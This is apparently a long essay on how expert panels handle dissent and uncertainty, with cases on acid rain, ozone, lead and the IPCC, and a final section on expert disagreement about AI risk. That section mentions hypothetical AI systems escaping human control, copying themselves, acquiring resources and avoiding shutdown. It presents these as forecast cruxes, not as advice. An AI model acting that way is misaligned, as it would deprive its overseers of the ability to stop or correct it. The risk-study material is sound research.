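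### Singer and the Nierenberg panel

In 1982 the White House science office asked William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to chair a review of American and Canadian research on acid rain. The office also suggested one of the panel's nine members, the physicist S. Fred Singer. The panel released its interim conclusions in June 1983 and called for cuts in sulphur emissions. The Harvard Crimson's *An Acid Reign* called this one of two reports that fundamentally changed the conflict, because the Reagan administration had been saying that it needed more research.

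*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) reports that Singer then wrote to the chairman of a House committee that the evidence of damage to soils was insufficient, without mentioning that the panel's other eight members disagreed. He was also supposed to write the final chapter, on the economic benefits of controls. The panel would not approve his draft, so it appeared as an appendix under his name alone.

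The more serious charge, made by Oreskes and Conway, is that Nierenberg softened the executive summary at the request of the president's science adviser, after the panel had approved the text and without telling the other members. When the members found out, the atmospheric chemist Kenneth Rahn wrote that "tampered with" might not be too strong a description. The ecologist Gene Likens called the meddling "less than honest".

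Nierenberg's family rejects this account. One of his children replied in a comment on Kastens (2011), *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*, that the panel had publicly called for cuts a year before the argument over the summary, and that the final report still did. Oreskes and Conway (2010) answered a similar letter from his relatives in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports*, pointing out that the letter's evidence came from the interim report. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Nierenberg could have supported cuts in public and still let the White House weaken the summary. The members' protests are good evidence that somebody changed the summary without their consent.

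The altered wording's effect on policy is harder to establish. A House subcommittee rejected an acid rain bill by ten votes to nine in May 1984, about three months before the final report came out. The wording therefore cannot have changed that vote, although an earlier and firmer report might have. *Is There Scientific Consensus On Acid Rain?* (Driscoll, Galloway and colleagues, 1985), which Likens and Rahn helped to compile, reprinted excerpts from six government reports so that readers could compare them.

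Singer was right about one thing, emissions trading. His appendix recommended it as the cheapest remedy, although he offered no working example. Congress adopted trading in 1990, and it helped keep costs down.

### Krug and the acid lakes

Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the federal acid rain programme, disputed how much of the acidity in lakes came from rain. He argued that forest soils are naturally acidic, that logging and burning had made many of them less so, and that the soils and lakes returned to their earlier state as the forests grew back.

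Dated lake sediments from the Adirondacks were evidence against this explanation. Krug was right that some lakes were naturally acidic, but wrong about the main cause of acidity in the most sensitive lakes.

The EPA treated Edward Krug badly. After he appeared on *60 Minutes*, the agency described him as a scientist of "limited credibility" on the fringes of his field, and later withdrew the remarks under pressure. Attacking his reputation did not help settle what had acidified the lakes. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992), a sympathetic profile, reports that the EPA also organised a secret, hostile review of his work, and that he could no longer find a job in his field. The EPA denied the allegations against it.

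Some later dissent is about importance rather than cause. Lipfert, a contributor to the same programme, accepts the basic chemistry in *What Did Happen to Acid Rain?* (2021) but thinks acid lakes may matter little nationally, because the central and western states were never at risk. This disagreement is largely about how much a regional loss should count, so more lake surveys would not resolve it.

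### Volcanoes and the ozone layer

After the Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988, Singer continued to argue that the science was too uncertain to justify eliminating CFCs. In 1991 he complained that the panel had relied on ground instruments instead of satellites. The satellite data showed larger ozone losses than the ground data, but the panel had set them aside because the satellites' instruments had deteriorated in orbit.

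Others blamed volcanoes. Dixy Lee Ray, a zoologist and former governor of Washington state, wrote in a 1990 book that Mount Augustine in Alaska had put 570 times as much chlorine into the stratosphere in 1976 as a year's production of CFCs contained. The estimate in the 1980 *Science* paper that started this argument was roughly one year's production, and even that was based on fallen ash, not on measurements in the stratosphere.

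The writer Rogelio Maduro popularised another claim, that Mount Erebus in Antarctica released more chlorine in a week than CFCs did in a year. Ray's own figures contradict it. They imply that about 500,000 tonnes of CFCs were produced in a year, while Erebus, at about 1,000 tons a day, would release about 7,000 tons in a week.

Rowland answered the sceptics in a 1993 address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Dozens of research groups had found CFCs in thousands of air samples from the stratosphere, which contradicted Ray's claim that the gases were also too heavy to get there. Rain washes out much of the chlorine from volcanoes. The 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico raised hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere by less than 10 per cent, and the much larger eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 raised it by even less. Yet the level rose steadily in the nine years between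 them, with no other explosive eruption.

Some members of Congress still listened to the sceptics. In September 1995 Singer told Congress there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Tom DeLay, the House majority whip, said his own assessment came from "reading people like Fred Singer". A few weeks later Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Could anyone have picked out the right dissenters?

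| Dissenter | View of the majority | New measurements? | Funding or backing | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson | Understated the risk | Yes | Public money and the oil industry | Mostly right |
| Needleman | Understated the risk | Yes | Public money | Mostly right |
| Ernhart | Overstated the risk | Yes | Lead industry, from the early 1980s | Mostly wrong; open at the lowest doses |
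| Singer on acid rain | Overstated the risk | No | Chosen by the White House | Wrong on damage, right on trading |
| Krug | Overstated the risk | Yes | Federal programme | Right about some lakes only |
| Ozone sceptics | Overstated the risk | No | Partly political groups | Wrong |

Across the three hazards, the dissenters who saw more danger than the consensus did were right and those who saw less were wrong, but only because all three hazards were real. By contrast, people who thought the fears for Germany's forests were exaggerated turned out to be largely right. The NASA scientist Donald Heath overestimated how fast ozone was disappearing, although he had new measurements and public funding and so would have passed every test in the table.

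New measurements are a somewhat better guide to whether a dissenter was right. Both dissenters who were mostly right had them, but so did Ernhart and Krug, and Kehoe collected data for decades while defending leaded petrol. A lack of measurements was more informative, since the dissenters who offered none were wrong about the hazard.

Funding explains scientists' positions less reliably than it seems to. Patterson had a substantial contract from the American Petroleum Institute, which declined to renew it after he published his views on lead. By Needleman's account, Ernhart published her criticism before the lead industry began to fund her. Oreskes and Conway attribute Singer's and Nierenberg's views to a Cold War fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism, rather than to money.

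Six cases are too few to support a rule, especially when Singer appears in two of them. A label assigned at random to two of the six would have a one in 15 chance of matching Patterson and Needleman. With three such labels, the chance that at least one would match those two is almost one in five.

Testing each dissenter's predictions worked better than judging the dissenter personally. Scientists could test Krug's explanation with lake mud and the claim about volcanoes with air samples. Such tests would not always have helped in time. In 1965 other laboratories could in principle have repeated Patterson's measurements of contamination, but nobody had the evidence to decide whether ordinary exposure was harming people.

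### Should a panel try to agree?

Patterson's chapter and Singer's appendix were both minority statements, which are dissents that a panel prints in its own report under the dissenter's name. A panel can do this without knowing who will turn out to be right.

The philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that panels should not aim for unanimity, because pressure to agree encourages members to hide their doubts or settle for vague wording. They prefer "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's position even if some of them personally disagree, provided the minority thinks it had a fair hearing. On this view, a panel earns its authority by arguing well, and it argues better when members have to answer a dissenting minority.

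Arithmetic gives a reason to be suspicious of unanimity. If 20 experts each had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right answer independently, all 20 would get it right only about 12 per cent of the time. Full agreement on a hard question suggests that the members influenced one another. That influence can be healthy, as when ozone scientists dropped some of their disagreements after studying the same data together, or it can come from deference, as it often did with Kehoe.

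Jeroen van der Sluijs, who studies scientific uncertainty, worries instead that a panel reporting only what everyone accepts will say little about the disputed questions, which may be the ones that matter most to policy. The geographer Mike Hulme adds that consensus makes an assessment easier to attack, because critics can claim that any dissenter or error refutes the whole assessment.

The main reply is that opponents of regulation can exploit visible dissent. Hulme notes in *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'* that Oreskes and Conway took their title from a tobacco executive's remark that "Doubt is our product". They argue that the press presented a few contrarians as experts and that politicians used their claims to justify inaction. A single objection in an official report could be used in the same way. A similar concern was part of the reason Watson had replaced the many ozone assessments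 with one.

Dissent that a panel leaves out of its report can still reach politicians. Singer reached DeLay through newspapers, magazines and congressional hearings, without any help from an ozone panel. On acid rain, his letter to Congress was misleading mainly because it left out the eight panel members who disagreed with him. A report that printed his objection beside the vote and the majority's answer would have been harder to misuse. But it would also have given an official platform to someone the White House had picked. The case for minority statements is therefore weaker when a government that wants delay can choose the dissenter.

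## How the design of a panel shapes what it finds

The rule on printing dissent is one of several that shape a panel's report. The panel's organisers also decide who sets the questions, who selects the members and whether industry experts may join. They decide who approves the summary, how the panel expresses uncertainty and how often it reports.

| Choice | Academy lead panel, 1972 | NAPAP | Montreal technology panel | IPCC |
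|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | The EPA, which paid for the review | Congress | Members of the treaty | Governments, after experts draft an outline |
| Who selects members? | Academy staff | Federal agencies | UNEP, which favoured firms giving up CFCs | Elected officers, largely from lists of nominees |
| Do industry experts take part? | Yes, including makers of lead additives | Yes, in some research | Yes, mainly users of CFCs | Yes, if selected |
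| Who approves the summary? | The Academy | Programme leaders and agencies | The experts | Governments, line by line |
| How does it state uncertainty? | In ordinary words | In ordinary words and survey figures | As the cut it judges feasible | In terms with defined probabilities |
| How often does it report? | Once | Interim report in 1987, final reports in 1990–91 | At least every four years | Every five to seven years |

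The question a panel studies can limit what it finds. NAPAP's interim report counted lakes that were acidic for any reason, so it could not show how many lakes acid rain had harmed. The British and Scandinavian academies asked what a given cut in sulphur would achieve, which was closer to what ministers had to decide.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its reviews have five main stages under the rules in IPCC (2013), and governments are most involved at the beginning and the end.

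1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, timetable and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers, called the bureau, choose from these lists and may add other experts whose publications they know. They aim for a mix of views, regions, sexes, and newcomers and veterans.
3. The authors summarise the literature. They must identify competing views that have significant scientific support, with the arguments for each.
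4. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Two to four review editors, who have not written any of the chapter, check how the authors respond.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the long chapters behind it, which means that they consider them balanced without negotiating every sentence.

The IPCC's review editors must make sure the text reflects genuine controversies, according to a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). Once a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

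Approval sessions usually last a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence or graph. A few objectors may talk to the authors informally at the back of the room. If there are many, two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair a separate group that can meet for days. The delegates and authors may agree on new wording, record the disagreement or delete the passage.

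Authors have some power in these talks because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

Governments that have approved a summary find it harder to dispute the science later in the UN climate talks. De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the text clearer. But authors may leave out a claim because they expect governments to reject it. Oil-producing countries have opposed even the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. Delegates rarely want the summary to name their country as a dissenter, so they usually ask to have their reservations recorded in the minutes.

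A government can approve a report's summary without accepting its findings. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, but stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed everything in it. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN talks. The Montreal panels publish without political censorship, and governments still used their findings to tighten the treaty. A panel can therefore influence policy without line-by-line approval, although cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made the Montreal panels' advice easier to follow.

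### The wish to agree

*Discerning Experts*, by Oppenheimer and colleagues, compares assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It found no fraud and little reason to doubt the assessments overall, but it also found that scientists on these panels tended to underestimate how severe a threat was and how quickly it might develop. Oppenheimer and colleagues summarise their explanation in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*.

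Many scientists fear that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance, so they look for conclusions that everyone can support. Suppose most experts think a number is between 1 and 10, but some think it could reach 100. Everyone can agree on "at least 1 to 10", so the panel reports that range. This can mislead a government that is comparing probable harm with cost. If four-fifths of the experts expect 5 and the rest expect 100, their average is 24, nearly five times what most expect.

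Scientists also tend to think that an exaggerated warning will damage their reputation more than an understated one. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, gives an example from ozone research. In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers attacked NASA. A spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable attack on scientists for being too cautious.

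The record of climate projections only partly supports their argument. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, and its next three were broadly right about temperature. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* quotes the researcher Amber Kerr, who also considers projections of overall warming broadly accurate since at least 1990.

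The book's choice of cases also limits what it can show, because all three hazards were real and a panel can underestimate only a real hazard. The experts who advised President Ford on swine flu also agreed with one another, but they overestimated the danger. The wish to agree may make experts too confident in whichever view is already common, whether or not that view is cautious.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet in the 2007 report

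If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or millennia. In 2001 the IPCC expected the ice sheet to remain stable until at least 2100. Over the next few years, researchers observed parts of it changing much faster than the computer models predicted. When the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, it could no longer trust the models, but it had no agreed replacement.

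According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC authors could use the models and attach warnings, publish several rough estimates side by side, present their total as a probable minimum, or add up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well. They chose the last option and counted the expansion of seawater as it warms, melting glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets. They also assumed that the recent acceleration in ice flow would neither grow nor fade, which added only about 3.5 centimetres to sea-level rise over 110 years (IPCC 2007).

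The resulting range for sea-level rise was 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. The table was labelled as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to the text of the IPCC summary, the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in line with temperature, and even larger values were possible. In the highest scenario, this increase would have raised the top of the range from 0.59 to 0.76 metres. Many readers remembered the table's figures without the warning about ice flow.

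For each scenario, the 2007 range was also narrower than the 2001 range, although the authors had become less certain about the ice. They had reduced the uncertainty in the parts they could model and left the most uncertain part out of the range.

It is less clear that the wish to agree caused this. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes the outcome partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and organised their work. Nobody interviewed for the paper mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to extracts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). Several of the 2007 report's authors defended the decision as the best available at the time, since the rough estimates had not yet passed peer review. Oppenheimer was not a neutral judge, as he had criticised the decision in print in 2007.

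The best evidence that design mattered is that other IPCC teams handled similar uncertainty differently. A separate working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level rise and stated how confident it was. The team that estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet showed the full spread of plausible results.

Later reports included faster ice flow in the main range. In 2013 the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.26 to 0.82 metres by the end of the century, and warned that a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. In 2021 it put the likely rise by 2100 at up to 1.01 metres under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, so governments could now see both the range most of the evidence supported and the disputed possibility beyond it.

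### Words with fixed probabilities

One reader may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90 per cent. The IPCC avoids this problem with calibrated language, in which each term stands for a published range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90–100 per cent |
| Likely | 66–100 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 per cent |
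| Unlikely | 0–33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 per cent |

In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it changed this to "very likely", which raised the minimum probability from 66 to 90 per cent.

A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Low confidence in a claim does not mean the claim is improbable. The scale lets a panel report a disputed danger without first agreeing that the danger is real, because members only have to agree that the evidence is weak.

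Readers can still misunderstand these terms. A "likely" range leaves up to a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it, so its upper end is not a worst case. The 2007 range for sea level covered 90 per cent of the model results, but the panel said it could not assess how likely the true value was to fall within that range.

### Asking experts one at a time

A panel that uses calibrated language still gives one judgement for the whole group. In expert elicitation, an interviewer asks each expert separately for a probability, or for a low, middle and high estimate, and for their reasons. The published results show whether the experts roughly agree or split into opposing groups. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, thinks this method would have suited the 2007 dispute over sea level.

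For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 specialists and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Under high emissions, the combined judgements implied at least a one in 20 chance that the sea would rise by more than 2 metres by 2100. The IPCC drew on this study for its low-confidence projections in 2021.

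Granger Morgan, an engineer who helped develop expert elicitation, discusses its failures in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). Experts are often overconfident, so the truth falls outside their stated ranges more often than it should. They may stay too close to the first number they think of, or give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind. On some questions, nobody knows enough to make a useful prediction. Averaging the answers can hide disagreement among the experts. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research.

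The results of expert elicitation still depend on who is asked. Interviews with prominent specialists on lead in 1960 would probably have produced confident estimates that leaded petrol was safe, because so many of these specialists relied on Kehoe's work.

### When to let industry in

The Academy's 1972 lead panel and the Montreal technology panel both used industry experts, but their results were very different. The lead industry stood to gain if the panel found no harm. It had also paid for most of the research, so outsiders could not easily check its experts' judgement.

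UNEP favoured experts whose employers had promised to give up CFCs, so the technology panel's engineers had little reason to call substitutes impossible. Other firms could also test the methods the engineers described.

The difference suggests separate rules for the two kinds of panel. When a panel judges a hazard, the makers of the suspected product should be able to submit data and comment on drafts, but other people should write and approve the conclusions. When a panel judges a technology, company engineers should be full members who declare their interests, alongside customers and competitors who can challenge them. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the Montreal Protocol's separate panels. This separation makes the rules easier to apply, because an engineer can help estimate what a substitute would cost without also judging how dangerous CFCs are.

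A technology panel can still be biased towards the substitutes that its members sell. Banning everyone with industry funding would exclude useful researchers, including Patterson, who had an oil industry contract. The IPCC's 2011 policy is less strict. Authors must disclose relevant interests, and the IPCC can make an exception for someone with a conflict if that person's contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict.

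### How often to report

A panel that reports rarely can be thorough, but its conclusions may go out of date. Governments had to wait six years after the 2007 report for the IPCC's next full assessment of sea level. NAPAP compared the policy options too late to influence the acid rain law.

Faster reports leave less time for review. The IPCC normally allows about eight weeks for each of its two main reviews. An annual panel that followed the same rules would spend nearly a third of the year waiting for comments.

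Small groups can respond more quickly. Velasco and colleagues describe a UN group of 15 to 20 experts on marine pollution that can meet at short notice to examine new threats such as plastic in the oceans. But its recommendations have to pass through several agencies, and it has no direct channel to the General Assembly. UNEP's International Resource Panel combines global assessments with narrower reports, some of which take less than a year. A short report on ice flow alone could have updated the 2007 range without reassessing the rest of climate science. The IPCC did not publish a special report on oceans and ice until 2019.

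## What experts disagree about: the size of AI risk and the evidence to require

Experts disagree about whether the most serious risk from general-purpose AI is real, how to measure it, and how much a government should know before it acts. General-purpose AI means systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models and the agents built on them. The disagreement is broader than the one among climate scientists in 2007, which concerned one part of a system they otherwise understood fairly well.

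### Three risks and four questions

Misuse happens when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by writing malware or planning a biological attack. Malfunction happens when an AI system fails to do its intended job. Loss of human control would mean that AI systems pursued goals nobody intended and people could no longer stop them.

| Question | Misuse | Malfunction | Loss of human control |
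|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Agreed | Agreed | Disputed, though few rule it out |
| What causes it? | Agreed that AI helps some attackers; disputed how much it adds to existing tools | Understood in many cases | Disputed whether advanced systems will develop dangerous goals |
| How large is it? | Disputed, especially for biological attacks | Known for some products; uncertain for critical infrastructure | Estimates differ more than a hundredfold |
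| What would a remedy cost? | Partly known for better defences; disputed for limits on AI models | Partly known from existing safety rules | No agreed remedy to price |

Malfunction is the easiest to study. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a typical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company Epic made a hospital tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the disease.

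Even prominent sceptics accept that misuse is a hazard. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI might give cyberattackers an advantage over defenders and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they question how much AI adds to the danger. Automated tools have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders use them too. A biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

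Cybercrime shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but these totals include crimes that needed no AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicts losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. By these forecasts, about two-thirds of the $70 billion would be lost even if AI progressed slowly.

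On loss of control, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) finds no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction, only general agreement that it is above zero. This agreement is very weak, since it includes both one in a million and one in five.

### What surveys of experts have found

The newest large survey of AI researchers with published results dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and her colleagues put several versions of a question about extinction to 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures.

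Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast was an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but it did not reach an even chance of every occupation being automated until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

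The results also depend on who answers. People who attended a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began. Critics of the 2023 survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, others object that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group ran another survey in 2024, but the page still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

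*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

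These figures are less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophe" meant any of three outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to society. A software failure costing more than $100 billion could therefore qualify even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

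The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a regular survey since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

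The experts see a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying that by the probability that it happens at all gives roughly 15 per cent by that date. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, over about the same period and with a much higher threshold for deaths. Some of the difference may come from comparing means with medians, and the Delphi definition also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. The results of these two serious studies, with hundreds of experts, are still difficult to combine.

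The institute also asked about a far worse event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid AI progress | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the description of progress by 2030. The panel's 2025 report at first presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress by then. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

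Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on how much AI will matter. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. There is no comparable sign of agreement on the chance of extinction. Across the panel's early questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so the disagreement is within fields rather than between them.

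### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that tried to find out why people disagree so much about the risk of extinction from AI. The institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

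The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. But three of the six concerned members who lowered their estimates cited a reason from outside the debate, the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Lack of effort doesn't explain the stalemate, since the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

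The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example of a fairly good crux. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent thinks some event has a one in five chance of happening by 2030. If it doesn't happen, she lowers her estimate to 0.41 per cent. If it does, she raises her estimate to 3.37 per cent, which is still far below the concerned group's.

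The question whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics wanted to see such a demonstration before they would believe theoretical arguments. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress produced no such model. But on average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

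Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

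These differences reflected two ways of reasoning about the future. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of argument. Concerned participants started from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. However, their estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned.

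The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute. The gap is therefore not evidence of how common either view is among experts. The project is better evidence that discussion alone does little to settle the question. The ozone scientists whom Watson brought together resolved many of their differences, but they had shared measurements to examine.

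### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" gives the most developed sceptical account. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades rather than years. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods from their applications and adoption. Researchers may improve a model quickly, but companies must then build reliable products, and other organisations must change how they work. Electric motors took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to have a clear effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to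 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety testing and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, rejects both the prediction that AI will be adopted slowly and the claim that people can stay in control without first giving AI the right goals. It also objects to calling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but not the reassurance about safety, because AI models develop abilities that even their makers did not expect.

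Technical progress in 2026 has been faster than the sceptics expected. In spring the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor had described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. That is no longer true at the leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the code. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have also been proved wrong or soon will be.

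None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's main economic claim, which allows methods to improve at any speed. Thompson noted in spring 2026 that American growth was still average and unemployment below 5 per cent, as they would expect. But the figures would look much the same in the early years of a faster transformation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against changing one's mind because a single product disappoints.

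Slow adoption also gives little reassurance about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. Their argument about loss of control depends on AI remaining a tool, which cannot be tested with employment figures.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal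 judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

A forecaster's record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The number is so high partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts might be enough, but no one makes that many.

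This affects the comparison of *pH* with *C* in the first section. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction in a world of 8 billion people. It would save 160 million lives on average if the risk is 20 per cent, as the concerned group estimates, and nearly a million if it is 0.12 per cent, as the sceptics estimate. Either figure would justify a very expensive policy, and one sceptic in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But if the true probability is one in a million, the policy would save 800 lives on average, and nobody can show that 0.12 per cent is closer to the truth.

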